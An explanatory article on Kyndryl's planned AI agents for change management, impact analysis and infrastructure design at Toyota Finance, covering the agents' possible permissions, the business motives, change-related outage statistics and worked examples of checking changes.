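# Kyndryl's AI agents in Toyota Finance's live IT operations

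## What did Kyndryl and Toyota announce?

Kyndryl is an American company that runs computer systems for other businesses. In October 2026, Kyndryl and Toyota Systems, the Toyota group's IT company, announced that they would use AI agents in the IT operations of Toyota Finance, which finances car purchases in Japan and issues credit cards. The agents are to work on planning and checking changes to Toyota Finance's computer systems.

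An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of steps, using tools such as searches, databases or commands. A simple chatbot only answers a question. If an engineer asks an agent whether it is safe to restart a certain server on Sunday night, the agent could look up the server, find the applications that run on it, check Sunday's schedule, find a clash and write a warning. Nobody would need to tell it which lookups to make or in what order.

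Kyndryl published its release no later than 14 October 2026, the day on which Dina (2026), in *Kyndryl will run AI agents inside Toyota Finance's live IT operations*, reported it for the technology news site The Next Web. By that account the agents will cover three areas of work:

- Change management, the process through which staff propose, assess, approve, schedule, carry out and review alterations to IT systems.
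- Infrastructure design, which means choosing and configuring the servers, storage, networks and cloud services on which applications run.
- Impact analysis, which means working out which systems, users and scheduled jobs a proposed change could affect.

Impact analysis is normally a step within change management, and a new infrastructure design usually reaches the live systems as a series of changes. So the announcement probably concerns a single process, from designing a change to deciding whether it can safely go ahead.

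The agents will work from Toyota Finance's rules, runbooks and operational schedules. A runbook is written step-by-step instructions for an operational task, such as restoring a database from a backup. The only output Dina reports is that the agents are to "flag inconsistencies and risks".

To illustrate what that could mean, suppose an engineer plans to update a database at 2 a.m. on the last Sunday of the month. The plan follows the runbook, but a job scheduled for the same hour posts loan repayments to customers' accounts, and an internal rule forbids database work while that job runs. The engineer would notice the conflict only by reading the runbook, the schedule and the rule together. A language model trained on public text may have learned a great deal about updating databases, but it can't account for this company's Sunday schedule unless someone supplies it. That is presumably why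 the companies stress Toyota Finance's own material.

They also stress that the agents will run in production, meaning on the live systems that a business and its customers depend on, rather than on the test systems where engineers try things first. Dina considers this the most important claim and compares it with a figure from Amazon's cloud division, whose head of agentic AI told a conference in September that almost 90% of the agent prototypes Amazon's teams had built never reached production. That figure explains why a supplier would mention production in an announcement. Toyota Finance can't be counted as a success yet, because the companies announced a plan and gave no date for it.

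They will apply the Kyndryl Agentic AI Framework, which is broader than a single program. Kyndryl describes it as a combination of a method for working with customers, its own technology, "human-centered experience design" and change management. (Change management here almost certainly has its other business meaning, helping staff get used to new ways of working.) A customer that adopts the framework is therefore buying some mixture of consulting and software, and an outsider can't tell from the name alone which software will run on Toyota Finance's systems.

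### The three companies

IBM spun out Kyndryl in 2021 to provide infrastructure services, which means keeping other organisations' servers, networks and mainframes running. On its Japanese arm's home page, Kyndryl calls itself the world's largest provider of these services, with thousands of corporate customers in more than 60 countries. Kyndryl also has other experience in Japanese finance. The same page features its work on AEON Financial Service's large move to several suppliers' cloud systems.

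Kyndryl, which supplies the agents, made the announcement with Toyota Systems, the Toyota group's IT company. The agents will work on systems that Toyota Finance depends on, so any change they examine involves at least three companies. How the companies divide the work is not public. The head of finance IT at Toyota Systems likened the approach to jidoka, Toyota's principle that a machine should detect an abnormality and stop so that a person can deal with it.

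Toyota set up Toyota Finance in November 1988. As of January 2012, its business covered car finance, credit cards, corporate finance and home loans, according to the company profile in Toyota's *Financial Services*. It added credit cards after loans. Toyota Motor transferred its credit card business to Toyota Finance in October 1999, and the TS CUBIC CARD followed in April 2001, according to a timeline elsewhere in *Financial Services*.

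Toyota Finance reported operating revenue of ¥304.2 billion for the year to March 2026, up from ¥239.1 billion four years earlier, and net profit of ¥34.5 billion in its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026). An exact customer count is harder to find. IBM's *Realizing enhanced business efficiency through generative AI*, a case study of a separate AI project at Toyota Finance, refers to "millions of people in Japan annually". This supplier's figure is too rough for calculations, but it is enough to show that a botched change could affect a great many borrowers and cardholders.

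Toyota Finance has its head office in Nagoya, though some sources say Tokyo. Its securities report, filed on 30 June 2026, gives the registered head office as 6-1 Ushijima-cho, in Nagoya's Nishi ward. In January 2012, however, Toyota placed the head office in a tower in Koto ward, Tokyo, and descriptions that still put the company there probably go back to that period.

Toyota Finance can also be confused with Toyota Financial Services Corporation, a wholly owned company that Toyota Motor established in July 2000 to manage the group's finance subsidiaries around the world. The names are similar, and in 2012 Toyota gave the head office of Toyota Financial Services as 6-1 Ushijima-cho, where Toyota Finance has its registered office today. The group also has separate finance companies abroad, including a Brazilian bank, a Polish bank and units in Sweden, South Africa and the Czech Republic,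 according to Toyota's timeline. The October announcement concerns Toyota Finance, the Japanese company, and Dina's report does not extend it to the others.

### How much may the agents do on their own?

"AI agents in live IT operations" could describe very different arrangements for a job like the Sunday-night database update. They differ mainly in what happens between an agent's conclusion and any change to the live system.

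An agent that only advises would read the plan, find the clash with the repayment job and write a warning. An engineer would then decide whether the warning was right and, if so, move the update to another night and carry it out. A mistake by the agent could cause harm only if the engineer believed it.

An agent that acts after approval would propose a new time, wait for an engineer to accept it, and then change the schedule and run the update itself. The engineer still decides, but based on the agent's description of what it will do. The agent also needs permission to alter the live system.

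An agent that acts alone would reschedule and run the update without anyone reviewing that decision first. Staff might see it later in a log, or might already have limited the kinds of changes the agent could make.

The published wording supports only the first of these arrangements. Flagging a risk means telling someone about it, and rules, runbooks and schedules are things to read. Dina doesn't mention agents approving or rescheduling changes, or running commands on servers. However, the sentence about flagging is a journalist's summary of the companies' words, so the choice of verb is weak evidence, and the summary could easily have left out a second function.

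We also can't tell much from the phrase "production environment" about what the agents are allowed to change, because it refers only to where they run. It applies both to an agent that reads the live schedule every hour but can't change anything and to one with an administrator's password.

The companies have not explained whether Toyota Finance's staff may ignore the agent's flags or whether someone must clear every flag before a change can go ahead. Required clearance would in effect let the agent delay work on the live systems, even though it only advises and never touches them. If staff may ignore the flags, the agent just provides a second check.

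Kyndryl's general products let agents do more than advise. In February Kyndryl (2026) introduced what it calls policy as code, machine-readable rules that software can use to check each action an agent proposes. Dina describes the resulting product as one that restricts agents to pre-approved policies, logs every action for audit and gives human supervisors a dashboard. The logging suggests that agents do take actions. But a "pre-approved policy" could mean that a person approves a whole class of actions in advance, and the agent then acts alone within those limits without anyone reviewing each case. It could equally mean a limit on which documents an agent may open. Dina's description covers what Kyndryl sells, and Toyota Finance's settings may be much tighter.

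The same gap appears in Kyndryl's other marketing. In April, Kyndryl (2026) launched Agentic Service Management, a package of assessments and blueprints for moving customers from traditional service operations to "autonomous, intelligent workflows at scale". Flagging inconsistencies is modest by comparison. The finance company may have wanted a cautious start, or the reported wording may have left out fuller ambitions. The kind of material the agents read makes a cautious start somewhat more likely, but confirming it would require a list of the agents' permissions.

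### What the companies have not disclosed

Dina states that the companies disclosed no contract value, timetable or measured result. The report also does not specify the language model, the number of agents or their permissions.

| Not made public | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Contract value | Whether this is a small trial or a large part of how Toyota Finance runs its IT |
| Timetable | Whether any agent is at work yet, and in which of the three areas first |
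| Measured results | Whether the agents catch problems that staff would have missed, and how many false alarms they raise |
| Language model | How capable the agents are likely to be, and which outside company, if any, processes Toyota Finance's internal documents |
| Number of agents | Whether one agent does all three jobs or several specialised agents pass work to each other |
| Permissions | Whether the agents can only read and advise, or can also alter live systems |

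Announcements of this kind usually omit the price, and a project that had not started could hardly have results. The more serious omission is what the agents are permitted to do, which the companies could have stated in one sentence (such as "the agents cannot make changes") without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

No further statement about the project seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Kyndryl's public remarks that autumn were about its business as a whole. On 4 November its chief executive, Martin Schroeter, told financial analysts that demand for modernisation was creating opportunities in areas including agentic AI (Kovar, *Kyndryl CEO*, 2026). Five days later Kyndryl (2026) announced a wider partnership with the software company ServiceNow under the heading of "trusted autonomous operations". On 26 November Business Standard's *Kyndryl delivery head says AI is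 creating new deep-domain engineering roles* (2026) described agentic workflows taking over routine execution from Kyndryl's engineers. These remarks are consistent with Kyndryl wanting its agents to do more than advise, but they don't show what the agents do at Toyota Finance.

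## Why do the companies want AI agents in live IT operations?

Toyota Systems has mostly cited quality. Its comparison with jidoka suggests the companies want to catch mistakes before a change reaches the live systems. Dina reports nothing about saving money or coping with fewer staff, but companies rarely give either reason in a joint announcement.

Jidoka has always saved labour too. The idea goes back to the automatic looms of Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company. The looms stopped by themselves when a thread broke, so one worker could look after many machines at once. An agent that read every change plan and flagged only the doubtful ones could similarly save work for an engineer who now has to read them all.

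Elsewhere at Toyota, a group under Jason Ballard, vice president of digital innovations, uses agents to monitor and manage uptime, the share of time that systems are working, according to Deloitte. Ballard said in 2025 that agents had to be part of operations to serve customers, staff and the company better. That reason is very general, but the choice of uptime as a first job suggests that his group was worried about outages. Toyota Finance may have different reasons.

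### Toyota Finance's earlier work with IBM

Toyota Finance was using generative AI, software that produces text or other content, well before the Kyndryl project. According to an IBM case study, conventional software had worked poorly for tasks that needed complex judgement. Toyota Finance's call centres also put great effort into writing answers to frequently asked questions, and the company had trouble finding experienced people to write them.

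Over ten months, Toyota Finance and IBM built and tested applications in a sandbox, a separate computing environment where experiments can't disturb live systems. They launched six projects there. One of them, a tool in use since November 2024, checks campaign emails to credit card members for breaches of rules such as Japan's Act against Unjustifiable Premiums and Misleading Representations, which restricts misleading advertising and excessive giveaways.

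IBM reports that the system cut the time spent checking emails and app notifications by 10% and improved accuracy. IBM sells the technology, and it doesn't say how long checking took before, how many messages there were or how accuracy was measured. Still, a supplier has little reason to invent such a small saving. A 10% saving is about what you would expect if a person still reads most of each message after the software has processed it.

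Another project drafted answers to questions from car dealerships. It was still being tested when IBM wrote the case study, and Toyota Finance hoped to put it into live use in February 2025.

The email checker compares a draft with written rules and points out problems, much as Kyndryl's agents would compare a change plan with a runbook and a schedule. Toyota Finance had used the checker for almost two years before the October announcement, which may have made the agents easier to accept. The checker gets most of what it needs from the email itself, but an agent checking a database update would first have to find out what other systems are doing that night, because the update's safety depends on it.

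IBM also describes a task force that collects ideas for generative AI from across the company, and a wish to move employees to more creative work. The Kyndryl project fits that programme, though it may not have originated there.

### Too few people who understand the old systems

Japanese companies have worried about IT staff for years. In 2018 the economy ministry warned of a "2025 cliff", when ageing and heavily customised systems could begin to cost the country up to ¥12 trillion a year. A 2019 forecast for the ministry put the shortage of IT workers in 2030 at between roughly 160,000 and 790,000. Both documents are now mainly of historical interest. People still quote the 790,000 figure, but it assumed rapid growth in demand and predates today's generative AI.

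More recently, about 85% of Japanese companies said they lacked enough people to lead digital transformation, according to a 2025 report by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. The figure is based on companies' opinions of their own needs, and it covers people who lead digital projects, not those who keep databases running overnight. Still, it shows that a Japanese company can't count on being able to hire the people it needs.

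Old systems make the shortage worse because few people understand them, and many companies intend to keep theirs. In October, Kyndryl (2026) published a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders. Its headline was that they put business outcomes ahead of replacing old systems. Someone has to keep maintaining those systems, and the person who knows them best may be close to retirement.

Suppose an engineer set up a lender's overnight jobs 25 years ago. One job appears to do nothing for eleven months of the year, then prepares tax documents every December. The engineer knows never to move it, but if nobody has written this down, a younger colleague could approve a change that breaks it.

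The Japanese government is trying to preserve this kind of unwritten knowledge in factories. NEDO, a government agency that funds technology development, ran a prize for AI agents. One of its two themes was making manufacturing workers' tacit knowledge explicit, and the other was customer support. The two themes drew 114 applications in total.

Agents that work from rules, runbooks and schedules would help with only part of this problem. They could find a warning on page 60 of a runbook that a tired engineer would miss, but not the purpose of the December job if nobody had written it down. A company would first have to get its experienced people to write down what they know, which might be worth doing even if the agents turned out to be mediocre.

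Kyndryl's Japanese arm describes a customer with a closely related problem in *クラウドに整備された共通開発プラットフォームでのシステム設計を支援するAIエージェント環境を構築*. The customer, an unnamed Japanese manufacturer, was moving its software development to a shared cloud platform. The manufacturer had previously prescribed most of the tools, so its developers had few technical choices to make. In the cloud, they had to think about network settings, security restrictions and which of many services to use.

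The manufacturer and Kyndryl set up a team of specialists to help developers. As projects multiplied, the specialists couldn't keep up, and developers sometimes waited almost a month between first asking for advice and receiving a working environment. The business departments grew impatient. Kyndryl responded with an AI agent that developers could consult, aiming to eventually let them complete designs without a specialist.

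This is a supplier's account of a different company, but it gives a more concrete motive than anything published about Toyota Finance: work at the manufacturer was waiting for a handful of experts. Infrastructure design is one of the three areas in the Toyota project, so a similar queue may exist there, though neither Toyota company is reported to have mentioned one.

### How Kyndryl makes money from automation

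Kyndryl's main business is managed services, in which a supplier runs a customer's systems for several years. Typically the customer pays a regular fee and the supplier promises a standard of service, such as a maximum time to fix a fault, with penalties if it falls short. Because the supplier pays its own engineers, it keeps the saving if it can do the same work with less labour, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

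A made-up contract shows why automation can help a supplier at first and hurt it later:

| Stage | Yearly fee | Supplier's cost | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | ¥100 million | ¥90 million | ¥10 million |
| After automation, same contract | ¥100 million | ¥80 million | ¥20 million |
| After renewal at a lower price | ¥85 million | ¥80 million | ¥5 million |

The supplier's profit doubles when its costs fall. At renewal, though, the customer knows that the work has become cheaper, and rivals with similar software are offering lower prices. In this example, the price then falls enough to leave the supplier with half the profit it had before automating. It may still have had to automate, because with costs of ¥90 million it would make a loss at the new price or lose the customer. An hourly contract is even worse for the supplier, because it can't bill for the hours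 it saves.

Kyndryl already runs 200 million automations a month, which save its customers billions of dollars, according to *Beyond automation* by its head of delivery (Cooper, 2026). These automations follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, and Cooper argues that such rules reach their limits in large environments built from many suppliers' products. Programmers can write a rule that restarts a server when its memory fills up, but they can't easily write one that checks whether a change plan in ordinary Japanese conflicts with a runbook. Agents would let Kyndryl automate some of the reading and judgement its engineers still do.

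Kyndryl's savings depend on what happens to those engineers. Business Standard reports that they are to redesign processes and build deeper knowledge of customers and their industries. *What really happens when organizations introduce AI agents* (Tamura, 2026) likewise presents agents as a chance to rethink how companies structure work rather than as a replacement for people. If Kyndryl moves the engineers to consulting, it saves nothing on wages and has to earn more from their new work.

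Kyndryl is also looking for ways to charge for something other than labour. In August it began selling what it calls "services-as-software" (Mitchell, 2026, *Kyndryl launches AI-driven modernisation services on Bridge*). These are ready-made workflows for jobs such as mapping which systems depend on which others and designing their replacements. Customers get them through Kyndryl Bridge, the company's platform for collecting operational data from customers' systems and running automations. Once Kyndryl has built a workflow, it can resell it to other customers at little extra cost. It could do the same with work done for Toyota Finance, and Toyota's name would help to sell that work to other lenders.

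Kyndryl's profit margin is thin. In the quarter to September 2026, its revenue fell 1.9% from a year earlier to $3.65 billion, and its net profit fell from $68 million to $59 million, according to Kovar. That is about 1.6 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. Savings equal to 1% of revenue would be worth about $36 million before tax, so even modest automation could matter a lot to shareholders.

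Kyndryl's revenue in Japan was $555 million, about 15% of the total and down from $581 million. American revenue rose from $899 million to $980 million over the same period, while revenue fell in Kyndryl's other regions. The exchange rate between the yen and the dollar may explain part of the decline in Japan.

None of these figures shows income from agents separately. Revenue could fall because customers left, automation pushed prices down, or Kyndryl dropped unprofitable work, and the totals would look the same. The Toyota announcement also came after the quarter ended.

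### Why "production" is the notable word

Dina's figure that almost 90% of Amazon teams' agent prototypes never reached production comes from Swami Sivasubramanian. HumanX, a conference held in Amsterdam from 22 to 24 September 2026, lists him as vice president of agentic AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. He also cited analysts' figures putting successful deployment at 17% of organisations. Dina names one of his five reasons for failure, that teams treat governance as an afterthought. In other words, they build the agent first and ask only later who may approve its actions and who will check them.

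Reframed's *AWS wants you to believe AI agents are ready for production* describes an earlier keynote in which Sivasubramanian complained about the same problem, calling it "proof of concept jail". A proof of concept is a small trial meant to show that an idea can work. AWS blames missing groundwork. Before an agent can act, somebody has to arrange where it runs, what it remembers, which identity it uses, how to secure it and how staff can observe it. AWS sells AgentCore, which supplies these things, so citing a high failure rate also helps it sell the product.

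The gap also has a mathematical cause. Debnath, an engineer who has worked with AWS's business customers, told the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, that small errors add up over a chain of actions. If each step has a 10% chance of going wrong, a seven-step task succeeds only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them along the way. A prototype can look good in a short demonstration and still fail at longer jobs. Debnath mostly blames flaws in the systems around the model, such as poor error handling, rather than the model's intelligence.

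But the 90% figure doesn't show that nine out of ten serious attempts fail, because engineers build many prototypes to learn something and then throw them away. If a prototype takes an afternoon to make, discarding nine out of ten may be sensible. AWS's own history partly supports this. According to McKinsey's *Lessons from our alliances*, teams in AWS's sales and marketing work at first built agents opportunistically for their own needs, and these solved local problems but had little combined effect. To interpret the figure, one would need to know how many of the prototypes were ever meant for production.

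The rate also depends on what people count. Fortune (2025) reported that Cox Automotive, a car-industry software company and AWS customer, considered more than 57 ideas for agents and moved 20, roughly a third, into full production. That is more than three times Amazon's rate, even though ideas should succeed less often than prototypes, since many never become prototypes. The 17% figure counts organisations, so a company with one working agent might count as a success even if it had abandoned fifty others.

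A figure can change meaning when it is retold. Enterprise DNA's *Amazon* (2026), which relays a talk by another Amazon executive, has a headline saying that 5% of *agents* reach production, but the summary beneath it seems to refer to 5% of *enterprises*.

Reaching production is weak evidence that an agent is useful, since it could run there for a year while engineers ignored every warning it produced. The word "production" is also easy to use loosely. GamesBeat's *Kyndryl and Google Cloud created 100 AI agents in 100 days* described the agents as already "embedded in production environments across industries and continents". If that is right, Kyndryl had passed this supposedly rare milestone many times before Toyota Finance. If it is an exaggeration, the word calls for equal caution in the October announcement.

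Kyndryl puts more weight on people in explaining the gap. Its chief information officer, Basile (2026), writes in *CIO perspective* that pilots go well but companies then struggle to expand them, usually because they lack confidence, readiness and guardrails rather than technology. She cites a Kyndryl survey of more than 1,000 business leaders in which 95% were using AI but only 42% were seeing a return on their investment, and 71% were not "workforce-ready". In June, Kyndryl (2026) went further and called workforce readiness the "difference maker" for returns. A survey can show that prepared companies do better, but that may be because well-run companies are better at both training staff and choosing projects.

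Kyndryl has also blamed existing infrastructure, which it says often can't support AI models reliably, according to Tech Newsday's *Kyndryl launches agentic AI framework to help enterprises bridge operations gap*. The company sells products or services for each problem it identifies, including assessments and governance services. In June it announced a product built on its Agentic AI Framework to move customers past trials and isolated workflows, according to クラウド Watch's *キンドリル、企業のAIエージェント活用に向けた「AIオーケストレーション・フォー・ビジネス」を発表* (2026).

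Basile's explanation seems the most relevant to Toyota Finance, because a tool that flags risks is of little use unless engineers trust it enough to act on its findings. Companies that have already invested in AI have evidently found the human side hard. According to *Kyndryl-Studie* (2026), a November press release, AI is paying off for more of them, but 98% would carry out their strategy differently if they started again.

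## What could agents do in change management, infrastructure design and impact analysis?

In an IT department, a change means adding, altering or removing any part of a system. Installing a security fix is a change, and so is moving a nightly job by ten minutes.

### How many outages do changes cause?

The most detailed figures come from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a financial regulator, which analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019. According to its report *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), changes accounted for 17% of the nearly 1,000 material incidents firms reported to it that year. Changes caused 24% of the incidents firms classed as high severity, but only 7.4% of those that customers could notice.

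About 1.6% of changes led to an incident, rising to 3.8% for "major" changes, which firms considered high-risk or high-impact. The average firm made 35,000 changes in the year, and 1.6% of that is 560 incidents, or almost eleven a week. An agent that read every plan would see about 60 harmless changes for each one that caused an incident, so it would have to be selective about what it flagged.

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a more recent survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. In February and March 2026, the institute asked operators to name up to three common causes of their major outages. Among the 122 with major network outages, 41% named failures of configuration or change management, which was the most common answer despite a fall of nine percentage points in a year. Among the 74 with major outages of IT systems or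 software, 51% named such failures, just behind the 53% who named faults in the software itself. These percentages are shares of operators, not of outages, and some of the configuration errors may have gone unnoticed for years.

Japanese financial institutions reported about 1,600 system failures to their regulator, the Financial Services Agency, in the year to March 2026. The agency's *金融分野におけるITレジリエンスに関する分析レポート* (*Analytical Report on IT Resilience in the Financial Sector*, 2026) attributes 39.2% of them to software faults and 29.3% to management and human causes. We can't tell from these categories how many failures came from changes, since a software fault could date from last night's update or from ten years ago. The most reliable estimate of that share for financial companies is therefore a seven-year-old British one, but the Japanese report describes many individual failures in useful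 detail.

### The life of a change

A fixed-rule script, like Kyndryl's existing automations, follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. The table shows where such a script and a language model could each help with a change, from request to completion.

| Step | What people do now | What a fixed-rule script can check | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Describe the change and list the systems it touches | Whether every required field has an entry | Spotting a system that the description mentions but the list leaves out |
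| Risk assessment | Judge what could fail and how badly | Whether the change touches a system on the critical list | Comparing the plan with runbooks, designs and reports of earlier failures |
| Approval | Accept or reject the plan | Whether the right person has signed | Spotting that a supposedly routine plan differs from the last one |
| Scheduling | Choose a date and time | Whether two listed times overlap | Finding restrictions that someone wrote in a note or an email |
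| Execution | Follow the runbook or start a script | Whether each command succeeded | Finding the passage in a runbook that deals with an unfamiliar error |
| Verification | Test the system and watch for problems | Whether services respond at normal speed | Linking customers' complaints to the change |
| Reversal | Restore the previous version | Whether a recent backup exists | Checking that the written procedure covers this particular change |

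A change request is usually a form with some free text. *FIXME* (2021), a paper on the reliability of cloud software, lists typical contents such as the purpose, the dates, the team, the parts of the system involved and a backout plan (instructions for undoing the change). A script can reject a form with an empty backout field, but it would accept "restore if necessary". A language model could point out that this phrase doesn't explain how to undo the change.

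Risk assessment depends on how much the assessors know. The FCA found that firms with fewer failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge, and that firms in general relied heavily on manual testing and colleagues' reviews. In one case from the Financial Services Agency, workers were replacing hardware in a new environment for a platform that several financial institutions share. The design document was hard to read, so they didn't realise that equipment they switched off shared some storage with the live system. Switching it off damaged the live system's files and made some internet banking services unavailable. Boredom wouldn't affect a language model, but it might also misread such a document, especially if the crucial fact was in a diagram.

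In the FCA's sample, the boards that review major changes approved more than 90% of them, and some boards rejected none in 2019. The FCA questioned how effective such boards were as a check. But engineers may fix or withdraw weak plans before the meeting, which would also help explain the high approval rate.

The wrong people may also approve a plan. Staff at a Japanese bank planned work on its disaster-recovery (backup) systems while the live systems were running. They mistook it for the usual annual drill, so their own department approved it instead of senior management. Nobody disconnected the cash machines from the recovery systems, and some cash-machine transactions failed. An agent that compared the plan with the previous year's could have pointed out the difference.

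The FCA's figures give no reason to start with emergency changes when introducing a fast automatic reviewer, even though people shorten the normal checks for them. Only 1.5% of emergency changes in the FCA's sample caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for all changes. That may be partly because staff already had an incident open for the original problem and didn't record another.

Scheduling a change is hard because its timing can affect other systems. At another Japanese bank, a contractor reported that the release of a new program was running late. The bank approved the release without realising how its timing would affect the national system for transfers between banks. The release mistakenly started one function twice, and some transfers failed. An engineer usually assesses a plan once, but the schedule around it keeps changing. An agent could recheck every approved plan whenever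 a time changed, which would be tedious for a person.

Fixed scripts are already good at execution, where the aim is to do exactly the same thing each time. Kyndryl (2026) reports that the automations it runs for customers use more than 8,000 certified playbooks, or sets of automated steps. A language model that improvised would be less consistent. A model could still help an engineer with an unfamiliar error, but its permissions would determine whether it could also act on the error.

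For verification, the simplest remedy may not involve AI. An employee at a Japanese money-transfer company misread the manual for restarting payments after a shortfall in an account. Nobody checked afterwards, and the payments stayed stopped until customers asked about them. The company rewrote the manual and added an alert, which needs only a fixed rule to keep repeating until someone completes the restart.

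Rollback reverses a change by returning to an earlier version. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes it as a common and efficient remedy for incidents that changes trigger. Engineers dealt with 8.9% of the incidents by rolling back software and 6.3% by rolling back configuration.

A written reversal procedure can still fail. On the first working day after one large Japanese bank replaced a system, it had to process about three times its previous peak number of scheduled transfers. Staff tried to halt the overloaded job with their forced-stop procedure, but it didn't work on that type of job. They had believed it could stop every job, and nobody had written down the exceptions. An agent reading the same documents would probably have made the same mistake.

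### Impact analysis as a search

Impact analysis starts from a dependency map, a record of which systems rely on which others. Here is part of one for an invented lender:

| System | Relies directly on |
|---|---|
| Repayment service | Customer database |
| Customer app | Repayment service |
| Statement export | Customer database |
| Billing job | Statement export |

Suppose an engineer wants to rebuild the customer database. The search first finds the systems that rely on it directly, which are the repayment service and the statement export. It then finds the systems that rely on those two, which are the customer app and the billing job. Nothing relies on the app or the billing job, so the search ends with four affected systems. Ordinary software can search thousands of systems this way in moments, without a language model.

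An agent would then compare the four systems with the job schedule. A job clashes with a change if it starts before the change ends and ends after the change starts. The agent needs end times too, because a job that starts at 00:30 and runs for an hour overlaps with a change that begins at 01:00. If the schedule lists only start times, the agent has to get the usual running times from another source, such as logs.

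Now suppose the billing job once took its data from an old archive. Last year a programmer switched it to the statement export, but nobody updated the map. The search now finds three systems instead of four. None of them has a job that night, so the agent wrongly reports that the rebuild affects no scheduled jobs, even though it followed every step correctly. The engineer can't tell this report from a true one, and may trust it more than a colleague who says "I think it's fine". The same outdated entry would produce a false alarm about billing whenever someone worked on the archive.

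Gaps like this cause failures. The Financial Services Agency describes a payment company whose payment system exchanged data with a separate loyalty points system. After a database failure in the points system, staff restarted a server but forgot to restart the function that passed data between the two systems, and customers then couldn't withdraw money. The agency attributes the failure to a poor understanding of how the systems depended on each other. One remedy was to write the dependencies down. Before that, an agent would have had no document of them to consult.

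Firms told the FCA that they needed to investigate what systems and data they had before they designed a change, and that ageing infrastructure made this difficult. Most firms in the review also didn't track their suppliers' changes, and even a perfect map of a company's own systems would not show when a supplier was planning an update. Third parties were behind 18% of all incidents reported to the regulator in 2019, and their own changes caused 22% of those, or about 4% of the total.

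A language model could help find where the search should start. *FIXME* connected change requests to a map by searching their text for the names of software images, which are packaged copies of programs. If that failed, it reused the links from similar earlier requests. A language model could go further and work out which server an engineer meant by "the old statements box".

The agent could also look for links missing from the map. If an incident report from two years ago mentions that billing stopped when the customer database went down, but the map shows no connection between them, the agent could flag the missing connection. Simple scripts could also list every scheduled job that is absent from the map, or every entry that nobody has confirmed for a year. An agent's report should include these gaps, so that readers don't take its failure to find a clash as proof that none exists.

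Dina lists rules, runbooks and schedules for Toyota Finance but no dependency map, although the companies may not have mentioned one. Kyndryl's ready-made modernisation workflows include dependency mapping, and Mitchell also lists discovery, which means finding out what systems a customer has. Without a map, Toyota Finance's agents would have to work out how systems connect from whatever information the runbooks contain.

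### Checking a design before anyone builds it

For infrastructure design, an agent would compare a proposed configuration with the company's standards, capacity needs and security rules. The standards might require an approved operating system and two servers in different buildings. The security rules might forbid direct connections between a database and the internet. A card issuer must also follow the card industry's rules.

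Capacity planning is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a database takes up 500 GB and grows by 20 GB a month, and an engineer proposes a 900 GB disk. The company's standard is that disks should stay below 80% full for two years. The database would reach that limit, 720 GB, in 11 months, so the proposal doesn't meet the standard. A script can do this calculation if it has the numbers. A language model could find them in a design document, or turn a request such as "it should survive losing a data centre" into specific requirements.

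Configuration deserves this attention. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026), a study of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, found that changes made after incidents were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to involve server configuration. This doesn't prove that bad configuration caused the incidents, because engineers may also use configuration to guard against other kinds of failure.

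One case from the Financial Services Agency shows what a good design check must catch. A large bank had two database servers and more than one network device, so that no single failure would stop the service. But both servers were connected through the same device, and when staff shut it down for maintenance, everything stopped. The bank believed its cloud supplier had set up the spare connections. The supplier did so for virtual servers, but customers who rented physical machines had to do it themselves, and the manual didn't explain this. The bank had tested for the failure of a server, but not of a network device. An agent that only compared the design with the manual could have missed the problem. To find it, the agent would have needed to check the actual connections, or at least ask who was responsible for them.

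Kyndryl's design-support agent already does related work for another customer, the unnamed Japanese manufacturer with the long waits for cloud environments. According to Kyndryl, a developer there now first describes the desired system in free text, with templates to help. The agent proposes several designs, lists their advantages and disadvantages, and recommends one. It then drafts an outline design with a diagram, the reasons for choosing each service, the network paths and an estimated monthly cost.

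Kyndryl's staff first broke the main uses into small tasks and tested whether each task's output fitted the next task. After several months of trials, they built a prototype in two months and released improvements roughly every two weeks. They also gave the agent the manufacturer's security and network restrictions, along with unwritten knowledge they had picked up while running the platform. Adding this information was probably the most valuable part of the work, because a general chatbot might propose a sensible design that the manufacturer's rules forbid.

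The wait has fallen from about a month to about a week, and the time developers and specialists spend on design and review has halved, though Kyndryl was still working out the details of the second figure. The agent was in a pilot at the time, and Kyndryl doesn't report how many projects used it or how often specialists had to correct its designs. Kyndryl also claims that customers needn't worry about proposals that break their policies, but a pilot is weak evidence for that.

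Kyndryl believes it could offer the same agent to other companies by replacing the customer's restrictions and adapting the screens. Nothing published shows that Toyota Finance, an obvious candidate, will use this software. The manufacturer's agent produces designs, whereas the reported task at Toyota Finance is to find inconsistencies and risks. Checking is probably the safer place to start, because an engineer still produces the design and can compare the agent's objections with it.

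### The 2023 stoppage of Toyota's plants

In late August 2023, Toyota stopped 28 assembly lines at 14 Japanese plants after routine maintenance went wrong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'*. The failure was in the system that processes parts orders, which was not Toyota Finance's, and neither Toyota Finance nor Kyndryl appears in Toyota's explanation.

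Toyota said staff carried out regular maintenance on 27 August, the day before the malfunction. While they were deleting and organising data that had built up in a database, the disk ran out of space and the system stopped. The backup servers ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so staff couldn't switch to them. On 29 August they moved the data to a server with more capacity, and the plants reopened the next day. Toyota ruled out a cyberattack.

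Deleting data can fill a disk, because databases commonly keep a record of each deletion so that they can undo it. Reorganising a table often means writing a new copy before removing the old one. A database can therefore need much more space during this work than after it.

A spare server protects against a fault that affects only one machine, but offers much less protection when both machines have the same limitation and receive the same work. The Financial Services Agency describes a similar problem at an organisation that clears payments between banks. During a move to a new system, a programming oversight left too little memory for an important table. The organisation moved both its centres at the same time, and the system went down on the first working day. The agency faults the organisation for not properly examining whether to move both at once.

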